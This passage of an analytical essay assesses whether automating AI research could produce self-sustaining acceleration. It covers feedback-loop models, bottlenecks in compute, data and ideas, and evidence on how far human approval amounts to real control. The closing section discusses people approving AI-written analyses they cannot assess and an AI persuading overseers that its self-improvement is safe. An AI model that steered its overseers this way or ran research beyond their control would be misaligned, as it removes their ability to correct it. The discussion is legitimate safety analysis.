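
The models above start with AI that can already replace a human researcher, so they can't show how close today's AI is to self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues, in their September 2026 paper, derive a condition that applies while people still do some of the work. It uses three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%:

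- **Return to research**: how much algorithmic efficiency eventually rises with research effort, after allowing for harder ideas. In Jones's model this is λ/β.
- **Response of research effort to capability**: how much more effective research a company gets when its AI becomes more capable.
- **Response of capability to efficiency**: how much more capable a model becomes when the company trains it with better algorithms.

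Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1: the percentage gain in capability from a 1% gain in efficiency, the percentage gain in research effort from a 1% gain in capability, and the percentage gain in efficiency from a 1% gain in research effort. For example, suppose these are 2, 0.4 and 1. A 1% gain in efficiency then makes the next model 2% more capable, which adds 0.8% to research effort and another 0.8% to efficiency. That is less than the original 1%, so the gains shrink each time around. If each 1% of capability added 0.6% to research effort instead, the 1% gain in efficiency would lead to a further gain of 1.2%, and the gains would grow.

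#### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because they estimate that efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. They set the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, rise with training compute. They assume that better algorithms help a model as much as the equivalent increase in computing power, which implies that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.

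The product then exceeds 1 only if the remaining elasticity is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

Almost no direct evidence exists on this number, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when nobody could show convincingly that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's researchers have since reported a fourfold gain in output. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16 = 0.087).

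The product is then about 0.56, well short of 1. For the product to reach 1 over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make researchers about 12 times as productive (e^(16/6.5) = 11.7), far more than even the optimistic survey suggests.

The estimate combines a fourfold gain for Claude Mythos Preview with a 16-point gap for Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview were 20 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, the gain would be 7% per point. But a fourfold gain reaches the threshold only if the gap is nine points or less, so the mismatch would have to be large to change the conclusion.

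#### How much the answer could move

The result is more sensitive to the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues take their figure of threefold growth in efficiency from a 2024 study of pretraining, but they also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth for the whole process of making a model. The table below shows how the product changes when one input changes and the rest stay the same.

| Assumption | Product of the three elasticities |
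|---|---|
| Calibration as published | 0.56 |
| AI doubles researchers' productivity instead of quadrupling it | 0.28 |
| Research effort doubled each year instead of tripling | 0.89 |
| Efficiency grew tenfold each year instead of threefold | 1.18 |

The last row crosses the threshold but probably overstates the case. If improvements outside pretraining count towards efficiency, the extra staff, data and computing power behind them should count towards research effort. Still, a plausible change to one input can reverse the result. In a METR note, two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

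The fourfold gain, by contrast, probably overstates the increase in total research effort, because it is a generous estimate of people's output, which is only one part of that effort.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose the first eight points raised researchers' productivity by only 20%. The next eight would then have raised it 3.3-fold, or about 15% per point, which is almost exactly the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is rising in this way. They point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which was much use to them.

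They also suggest estimating the response from how companies spend their money. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI researchers shows how much it thinks they contribute. The response to capability is that share multiplied by a number that measures how much better AI counts relative to more AI. Older studies put this number between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, a company would have to spend more than half of its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold, and at 0.15, even spending all of it would fall just short.

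No company publishes this share, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low, even though OpenAI reported a hundredfold rise in part of its computing budget. The method also covers only the benefit of smarter AI researchers. Better algorithms can make each AI researcher cheaper to run, and when Cunningham and colleagues add this second loop, it can push research past the threshold even if the first loop is too weak to do so alone.

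### How much of each gain gets through

A company gains nothing from its AI's discoveries until it has checked them and built them into a successor. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev gives this step its own term. His condition for self-amplification is that a "reproduction number" exceeds 1:

reproduction number = χ × *a* / σ

The gain *a* is how much an improvement in AI could raise later research productivity, and χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, integration and training. The hardening rate σ is how much the same improvement lowers productivity by using up easy ideas. Suppose an improvement could raise productivity by 3% but makes further progress 1% harder. If half of the gain survives, the reproduction number is 1.5 and improvements amplify one another. If only a quarter survives because of a queue for review, the reproduction number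 is 0.75 and the effects of improvements fade.

Burtsev stresses that χ is different from autonomy. People can keep χ high by evaluating AI's work quickly and well, while a fully autonomous laboratory may have a low χ because much of what it produces doesn't work. Removing people therefore helps the feedback loop only if the machines are good at telling sound results from bad ones.

The formula does not include the baseline pace of research. Money and computing power can make progress fast without making it self-amplifying, and a loop that has just become self-amplifying may look like an ordinary good year. Steeply rising benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence either way. Burtsev thinks measuring whether each gain in research ability produces a larger one would be more informative.

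Feedback that never crosses the threshold can still save a lot of time. Burtsev simulates the time between two milestones he labels artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence. Without feedback, the gap is 72 years. Weak feedback, with a reproduction number that always stays below 1, cuts it to 53 years, and the strongest feedback he tries cuts it to less than six months. He chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism, so the results are not forecasts.

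In the runs that do cross the threshold, the reproduction number later falls back below 1, largely because Burtsev assumes that any one approach to AI has a fixed limit and that progress gets much harder near it. A new approach could raise the limit and start another burst.

### Loops that combine

A company's improvements also help its competitors, whose own improvements then help the company. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads to further improvement 0.7 times as large at the same company and, through published papers and departing staff, 0.4 times as large at the other. Neither company could sustain the process alone, because 0.7 is less than 1, but across the two companies each improvement leads to 1.1 times as much further improvement. Burtsev's model allows for this, so measurements inside a single company could miss self-amplification across the industry.

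Improvement can also feed on itself through money. More capable AI earns more revenue or attracts more investment, which pays for more chips and data. The fuller version of Cunningham and colleagues' condition adds the contributions of the different loops, so if the software loop contributes 0.56, the others need to contribute the remaining 0.44. If the money paid only for training compute, each point on the capabilities index would have to raise the company's budget by about 7%. That doesn't sound impossible, but investors supply most of these budgets, and they respond to what they expect from AI as well as to what it can do.

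This kind of acceleration involves growing computing power, so it is self-sustaining only in the looser sense that AI's own success pays for that growth. It would also take longer, because someone has to build the chips and power plants.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these ideas with several research sectors, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In one simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of research in the other sectors leads growth to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks in the model don't overturn the result if automation spreads quickly enough.

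This is probably the most dramatic estimate in the recent economic literature, but it assumes full automation of software research, which no company has achieved. The 5% figure still shows how much a small contribution elsewhere can matter when software is already close to the threshold. Whether growth could reach a singularity is a separate question.

### Generation time

In these models, a singularity is a date at which some quantity becomes infinite. The first column of the earlier table contains one. Its doublings take 1 year, 0.93 years, 0.87 years and so on, which never add up to more than about 15 years, so under the equation efficiency passes every finite level within that time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen. The usual view is that the equation describes part of the rise well but stops working before the singularity.

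His own objection is that, in the equation, every improvement helps with the next one immediately. In practice, the company first has to build and test a successor, a delay called the generation time.

For example, suppose an AI with ability *A* can increase that ability by *A*². If the improvement is continuous, an AI that starts at 2 reaches infinity after half a unit of time. If it happens in separate generations, ability goes from 2 to 6, then 42, 1,806 and more than 3 million. This growth is very fast, but ability always stays finite because a finite number of finite steps can't add up to infinity.

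Ord proves that stepwise growth of this kind reaches infinity by a fixed date only if the generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period, and the total gain also grows without limit.

He illustrates the first condition with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so after four years the researchers would have completed infinitely many doublings.

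Generations can shrink towards zero length without infinitely many of them fitting into a finite time. If they took 2 years, then 1, ⅔, ½, ⅖ and so on (2 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5), their total length would grow without limit. Total improvement would therefore be finite at every date, even if each generation improved on the last by an enormous factor. On Solomonoff's timetable, infinitely many generations fit into a finite time, so total improvement would grow without limit by a fixed date even if each generation added only the same small amount.

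Real generation times almost certainly can't approach zero. Ord notes that an AI agent can redesign its own scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks) within seconds, while a better pretraining method takes months and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology takes decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so they probably run out of useful changes unless the slower loops also make progress.

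Suppose Solomonoff's researchers can never complete a generation in less than a month. The first five doublings take just under four years. The sixth would otherwise take about three weeks, but it takes a month, as does every one after it. From then on, the growth rate stops rising and growth is an ordinary exponential, with speed doubling every month and increasing 4,096-fold each year.

Ord expects something like this to be the usual pattern if AI takes over its own development. Progress would speed up while AI shortened the generation time, settle into a much faster exponential than before, and then level off as the AI approached some limit. Growth would normally be very fast but finite, and a true singularity would need special conditions. Burtsev's equations give a compatible result. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, an improvement's effect can grow at most 1.5-fold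 every six months, however much research the company does in between.

This weakens the claim that growth would go to infinity, which is what Cunningham and colleagues mean by "intelligence explosion". Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration could still hold, because it requires only that the growth rate rise with capability. The result also wouldn't necessarily be safe or manageable. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, without any further acceleration, society would have to absorb a decade of progress every year.

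#### What measurements can show

Ord also shows that no measurement over a limited period can prove that growth is heading for a singularity. If a measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, Jones's equation with AI labour would suggest a coming singularity, but growth that kept rising by ten percentage points a month would never reach one. An elasticity above 1 is some evidence of an explosion, but the outcome depends on how the elasticity and generation time change later. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

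Whether progress looks exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen at a roughly steady rate. But each fixed gain in Elo multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. An upward bend in a graph of AI capability may therefore be partly a result of the units. The product in Cunningham and colleagues' condition partly avoids this problem, because changing the scale raises one elasticity and lowers another to match.

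Some measures could go to infinity without anything strange happening. METR's time horizon, for example, is the length of task that an AI can complete with a given reliability. An AI that never failed at this kind of task would have an infinite time horizon, but it could still be slow to learn or bad at choosing research projects.

### Automation without acceleration

Full automation adds a great deal of labour all at once. Later progress depends on the return to research and the generation time, and automation doesn't determine either of them.

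Suppose a company's algorithms have been tripling in efficiency every year, and it then replaces its researchers with AI that does ten times as much work. With λ at 0.6, progress immediately becomes four times as fast. If β is 0.8, the pace falls from that day on, since each improvement adds less labour than the company needs to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. But growth returns to its old rate only after efficiency has risen a thousandfold, which takes about three and a half years instead of the more than six it would have taken at the old rate. People living through this period could easily feel they were in an explosion, even though progress was slowing the whole time.

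Self-sustaining acceleration can also begin before full automation, because none of its conditions requires AI to do all the work. How long it could last with people still involved depends on whether AI's work can substitute for theirs. Suppose people keep 10% of the work, and efficiency would otherwise feed back as in the first column of the table, with a return to research of 1.2. Under Amdahl's law, the acceleration stops sustaining itself once AI does its share about 1.8 times as fast as people used to. If people keep only 1%, it can last until AI is about 20 times as fast.

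Under the milder Cobb-Douglas model, in which extra AI work can partly make up for scarce human work, the 10% share doesn't stop the acceleration. A 1% rise in the AI's work still adds 0.9% to research effort, however fast the AI gets. Multiplying 1.2 by 0.9 gives 1.08, just above the threshold. A company could keep people in charge while progress fed on itself, though each doubling would take only about 3% less time than the last.

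## Would shortages of computing power, data or new ideas stop an acceleration?

A feedback loop strong enough to accelerate research can weaken as it runs, because AI increases the supply of only some of the things research needs. A company can copy an AI researcher in minutes, but it can't copy the chips that test the researcher's ideas, and copies of the same AI tend to have the same ideas. Whether a shortage stops an acceleration depends on how well a company can make up for it with resources it has plenty of.

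### Chips for experiments

A team with twenty ways to filter its training data could train a small model on each version and compare the results, which takes a lot of experimental compute (computing power for testing research ideas). Or it could study the data closely, rule out fifteen of the filters and test the other five. If this works, thought and compute are *substitutes*. They are *complements* if nobody can tell which filter is best without a trial, because the team then needs all twenty runs however clever it is.

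Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. The table shows how much a company's total research effort grows if AI multiplies its thinking while its number of chips stays the same, assuming thinking and chips start equally important.

| Thinking multiplied by | Complements (elasticity 0.5) | In between (elasticity 1) | Substitutes (elasticity 2) |
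|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

With complements, research effort can never more than double in this example, even if the company runs a billion AI researchers.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. A company that can easily substitute one for the other should respond by buying far more computing power per researcher. On this reasoning, the 27 yearly observations give an elasticity of 2.58, which would make the two strong substitutes.

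Their second model accounts for experiments having to grow along with the AI models they are meant to improve, so it counts how many near-frontier experiments a company can afford rather than how much computing power it has. The estimate then falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. The two models give different estimates because each unit of computing power became cheaper while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive.

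The data can't settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power each company used for experiments, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. In the second model, this assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments in 2024 and 10% for final training runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't matter, but both results could be wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

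The answer depends largely on how predictable good ideas are. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, compares research to searching a landscape for its best point. If the heights are random, thinking doesn't help, and the searcher has to test one place after another. If the landscape has some structure, an AI could learn it and skip most of the tests.

Researchers can often predict the result of a large training run from several small ones. A company that can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size gets a thousand times as many useful experiments from the same chips. This is a one-time gain if its predictions never improve. But AI that kept getting better at predicting could keep getting more from those chips, and this seems the most promising way around a shortage of computing power for experiments.

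On small problems, a shortage of computing power may hardly matter. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. METR (2026) interviewed two contributors with 25 records between them, who had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing power in total. One said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". But a run in this contest takes less than two minutes, while testing some ideas about frontier models costs millions of dollars.

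### Methods that need large training runs

Training compute, the computing power used to train the final model, could be a limit even if experiments needed none. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the source of that gain. They replaced the improvements in a small modern model with older equivalents, one at a time, and measured how much more computing power it then needed to perform as well. Most of the improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of 2, and all of them together by less than a factor of 10.

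Gundlach and colleagues then compared designs at several sizes, including LSTMs, the kind of network that Transformers replaced. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as a Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more data contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else they included contributes 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total of about 3,360. The 2 changes whose benefits depend on scale, the switch to Transformers and the better rule, make up 88% of that total in logarithmic terms.

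That is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters. Few people have studied how to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Fogelson has also stressed that the paper measures how well models predict text, not how useful they are. Even so, the paper gives good reason to think that much of the progress came from two discoveries that helped more each year as companies bought more chips, rather than from a steady stream of new ones.

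The usual measure of progress can be misleading. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network works on each word. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not grow relative to ordinary Transformers.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of the problem, in which capability equals training compute times the quality of the algorithms, but any quality above the level of training compute has no effect. With training compute of 100, raising quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company has more chips.

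Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would also halve the return to research, lowering Davidson and Houlden's central estimate from 1.2 to 0.6, well below the threshold for acceleration. Forethought generally thinks an explosion is possible, but accepts that fixed training compute could very plausibly prevent one driven by software alone.

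Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were looking for them. Companies expected to have far more chips every year, so they had little reason to perfect small training runs. Without those chips, nobody could have tested the large-scale methods. An AI that had to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips would look for different methods, as university laboratories already do.

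The NanoGPT speedrun gives this reply some support. With the hardware and target fixed, contributors made training 33 times faster between 2024 and 2026. Many of the early gains came from existing techniques developed elsewhere, and some came from using the chips better rather than reducing the number of calculations. But METR found that a further 1% improvement still took about 16 hours of work as the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. A fixed stock of chips would probably slow algorithmic progress a good deal, but nothing here suggests that progress would soon stop.

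The stock of chips could also grow if AI earns enough money to pay for more, but that takes time and public consent. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Better data

Some of what is counted as algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, notes that the Chinese model Qwen3 has almost the same design and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs vastly better. Llama 2 learned mostly from random web pages, while Qwen3 learned from huge amounts of artificial maths, code and exam-style questions, which teach the skills that benchmarks measure. AI companies also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write examples. If progress comes from better data, faster work on algorithms might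 not speed it up much.

Millidge admitted that the argument was "theoretically just vibes" and proposed training old and new designs on old and new data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports much the same experiment. It combined seven model recipes with seven public data sets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model recipes.

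The models were very small, and small models may benefit more from carefully chosen data because they have less capacity to spare for bad text. Patel and Han also think that the main value of better designs was to make huge training runs possible, which their experiment couldn't measure. The result covers only pretraining, while many recent gains have come from reinforcement learning. Most of the data sets were also selected from the same copy of the web. This is more worrying for the future, because a company that keeps selecting more strictly will eventually run out of good pages.

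AI can do some of the work of improving training data itself. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's point that many past improvements in data look like things automated researchers could find by training small models on different selections of data and keeping the best selection. AI can also build new training tasks. Setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, so an AI can learn from problems at the edge of its ability. It can also think about a problem for a long time and then train its successor to give the same answer quickly.

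Forethought expects AI progress to get harder once AI passes the best human experts, because there will be no better human work to learn from. But it argues that the extra difficulty will apply to every later step. If successive steps would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months and each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so progress is slower but still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages made an explosion take more than twice as long.

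This argument depends on the handicap staying the same. It probably would in mathematics and programming, where machines can check answers to very hard problems. In work that depends on judgement, checking may become harder as the AI's answers go beyond what anyone can assess, and the handicap could then grow with each step. Forethought also accepts that a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research in the first place, since companies have plenty of code to train on but few records of good research taste.

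### Apples out of reach

Ideas might run short in a more specific way, with plenty left to find but few that AI can find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly and cheaply but reaches only the lower branches. People pick slowly but can reach the whole tree. If the robot reaches a share λ of the apples, then:

apples left = λ × (share of low apples that neither has picked) + (1 − λ) × (share of high apples that people haven't picked)

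Suppose the robot can reach 40% of the apples, and people have already picked half the apples, evenly across the tree. That leaves 20% of the original crop on the low branches and 30% on the high ones. The robot soon clears the low branches, and progress jumps sharply. After that, running it again or buying a hundred more robots adds nothing, and people go on picking the high apples at their old pace until a taller robot arrives.

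In this model, each generation of AI brings a jump in progress rather than a permanent rise in its speed. The economic models in the last section can't produce this pattern because they represent the state of research as a single number and don't track which ideas remain.

METR tested the prediction on the NanoGPT speedrun. It let six models work alone, starting from a record set in March 2026, and spent up to $10,000 on each. Claude Opus 4.8 cut the training time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, with most of the gains coming in the first few thousand dollars of spending. The apparent gains of two older models were noise. METR estimated that people need about $2,500 of labour for each 1%, so a person would have matched Opus 4.8 for about $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought roughly 70% of the better models' ideas were worth keeping, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling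 with knobs".

The agents wasted money on unnecessary experiments, and earlier AI systems had already found some of the easiest improvements. The estimate for human labour is also very rough. At $10,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8 would match a person's progress up to a budget of $14,400.

Newer models get much further. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs by 18 models on a related task, improving the part of the training code that adjusts the model being trained after each step. GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, Opus 4.8 closed 39% and Claude Fable 5 closed 82%. No model beat the record. Fable 5 had closed about 41% after a day, so it kept finding improvements for much longer than the agents in METR's test. Some of these models may have seen parts of the human solution in training, so the results may overstate how far they can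 get on their own.

The apple-picking model also allows for an explosion if the apples make the next robot taller. Suppose each apple adds a centimetre to the robot's height. If there are two apples in each centimetre just above its reach, one more centimetre of height brings two more apples, which add two more centimetres, and so on without human help. With only one apple for every two centimetres, the growth dies away. Nobody knows how densely ideas are packed just beyond the reach of today's AI, and the density probably varies. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to find many improvements in how companies prompt and equip a finished model, where trials need little computing power, and fewer in pretraining.

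### Acceleration in a few skills

The feedback loop only requires AI to get better at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. AI could become much better at cutting the cost of training while its ability to run a hospital or settle a dispute improved no faster than before. Mathematics and programming would probably speed up along with AI research, because a machine can check the answers there too.

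METR measures its time horizon mostly on tasks with clear answers. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that current agents do substantially worse when evaluators judge their work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

Forethought replies that learning methods carry over to new tasks much more easily than skills do. A network trained to play chess can't play Go, but the program AlphaZero used one learning method to master both. The Transformer began as a way to process language and now works for images, sound and robots. An acceleration confined to AI research could therefore produce a method that learns almost any job from a few examples. To supply those examples, Forethought calculates that 1,000 people recording their work for four months would provide about 300 years of experience. This is a good reason to doubt that the acceleration would stay confined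 to AI research for long, provided that AI finds such a method and employers agree to share recordings of their staff's work.

Within AI research, the acceleration could be narrower still. In the earlier example of a training process with two equally expensive parts, AI improves only the second. At first, a 1% saving in that part cuts the total cost by 0.5%. After a tenfold improvement, the second part is only an eleventh of the total, so a 1% saving in it cuts the total by just 0.09%. If each 1% off the total lets AI find another 3% saving in the second part, then each 1% at first leads to a further 1.5% off the total, which is well above the threshold. After the tenfold improvement, it leads to less than 0.3%, which is far below. The acceleration is therefore brief, and another can start only when AI learns to improve the first part.

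### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert believes that AI is already improving itself but expects friction to keep progress "more linear than exponential". In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he describes three kinds of friction. First, agents are good at raising a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. Second, each added agent helps less, because agents think alike and someone has to direct them. Lambert doubts that many people could come up with 300 to 400 useful tasks for agents every day. Third, companies will keep arguing over who gets the chips, so they are unlikely to give an AI billions of dollars' worth for its own experiments.

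The friction Lambert describes is real, but a claim of "linear" progress is hard to test without specifying what is growing. Training efficiency has grown exponentially for years, and it could continue to do so while users notice only steady improvement.

Lambert's doubts about new ideas are easier to check, at least in mathematics. He expected AI to be excellent at small improvements but worried that it wouldn't produce the conceptual leaps that open up new approaches. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis by djbinder on LessWrong (December 2026), found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics were resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than between 1992 and 2025.

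Cunningham and Shetty had used earlier results in mathematics to support the apple-picking model. They quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that AI had helped to solve about fifty of Erdős's problems, the easiest ones, and that about six hundred remained. Tao compared AI tools to machines that can jump two metres and so clear only the lowest walls in a mountain range. He guessed that the next big advance might breach "a few more". The later results went well beyond that. They fit the model, in which a taller robot reaches new branches, but they also make it risky to assume that any particular branch will stay out of reach.

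Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, however, because a computer can check a finished proof without anyone having to train a large model. The proofs show that AI can find ideas that people had missed for decades, but they are weak evidence that it can tell which untested idea will improve a frontier model. They also do not relieve a shortage of chips. Lambert's three kinds of friction largely remain too, because a frontier model has to do well on many measures at once rather than pass one clear test, as a proof does.

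### Limits that depend on who directs the research

The supply of chips limits research in the same way whether people or AI systems direct it. An AI system that chose every project would still have to test its ideas and train its successor on the hardware it had, and it would face the same problem as human researchers with methods that need large training runs. It would also have no more good web pages to train on than human researchers have for their models.

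Other limits apply only while people direct the work. They include the time people spend setting goals and judging results, the number of agents one person can keep busy, and the time committees take to allocate chips. A company could remove all of these limits by letting AI make the decisions.

But AI research without people would meet limits that people had been helping it avoid. People can find some ideas that AI can't, and they can often learn a new technique from a single paper. Today's models know the Transformer so well because they have read millions of human explanations of it, and nobody will have written those for a technique that an AI invented last week. Forethought calls this disadvantage a "paradigm tax". To overcome it, AI would have to generate its own teaching material or learn to learn from less. Until it can, a company that takes people out of its research may take each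 step faster but run out of possible steps sooner.

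## Does human direction make rapid progress safe?

A company that keeps people in charge of its research will often progress more slowly than it could, and it usually accepts the delay for safety. The delay adds little safety if those people don't actually control the research. Even people with full control may want something harmful, or may get what they want faster than everyone else can adapt.

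### Approval, understanding and the power to stop

Suppose the AI agents in the project to train a cheaper model give the research lead a 60-page analysis, in which they report that a new recipe cuts the cost by 40% and passes every safety test. The lead signs, and the training run begins. The signature is formal approval, and the company can easily prove that the lead gave it.

Proving that the lead understood the analysis is harder. One test is whether the lead could have said in advance which results would count against the recipe. The lead also needs a practical way to refuse. The lead may not have one if a rival is about to release a better model, or if the company has nothing else to run because nobody has maintained the old recipe.

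People can have one of these kinds of control without the others. An engineer may see exactly what is wrong with a training run but have no say in decisions about it, and a board that can cut the power within a minute may not know when it should.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes a working group that tried to list the conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. The group first had to ask whether the term covers a process in which AI does all the work and people only supply hardware and approve each step. Conitzer worries that people in this position would stop understanding the process but let it continue because the AI argued that it was safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque AI system has labelled someone "high-risk", and he asks whether the judge would ever go against the label. If experienced judges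 defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, he reasons, people will struggle to argue with a superhuman AI about an even more capable one.

### How often people overrule a machine

Judges do go against such labels. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge decided whether to require cash bail or release people without it. A scoring system based on age and criminal record produced a recommendation for each of about 1,900 cases, but the judge saw it in only half of them. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 24.5% of the cases where it was visible and 30.1% of those where it was hidden.

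This judge agreed with the machine three quarters of the time, but mostly not out of deference, since the judge would have agreed about 70% of the time without seeing the recommendation. Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points and didn't make the decisions measurably more accurate. Always following the recommendation would have tended to give worse results than leaving the decision to the judge.

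Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research on courts and found that judges often overrode the recommendations and showed no sign of over-reliance so far. In one study, the influence of the recommendations fell over time. However, judges may not describe their own independence accurately. In interviews with eight judges, *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) found that some who said they focused on the details of the case often deferred to the scores.

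So the evidence from courts gives little support to Conitzer's premise. His conclusion could still be right, because a research lead may be in a weaker position than a judge. A judge can learn things about the defendant that the score leaves out, and has made similar decisions for years. The research lead may have only an AI-written analysis of experiments that AI ran.

Experiments with chatbots come closer to that situation, and people do much worse in them. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. Two thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting one to others. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems,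 while people with access to one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Nave, quoted in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), says people adopt the AI's decision as their own "without recognizing the transfer has occurred".

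The participants had little at stake, and a researcher whose career depended on the answer would presumably check more. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, this raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%, so they still accepted most of it.

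Expertise also helps people resist wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The radiologists could see the images themselves, so direct access to the evidence does not guarantee independent judgment.

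Results from ordinary medical work are more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that found no detectable difference between the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help and doctors who didn't. The doctors don't seem to have simply copied its assessments.

People can override an AI often and still oversee it badly. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time, and people rejected it in 30.5% of trials. About two thirds of the advice they rejected was correct. They accepted good advice or rejected bad advice in about 64% of trials, so they would have done better by accepting all the advice. If a company reports how often its staff reject an AI's proposals, outsiders learn little about human control unless they also know how often the staff were right.

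### A handover that nobody notices

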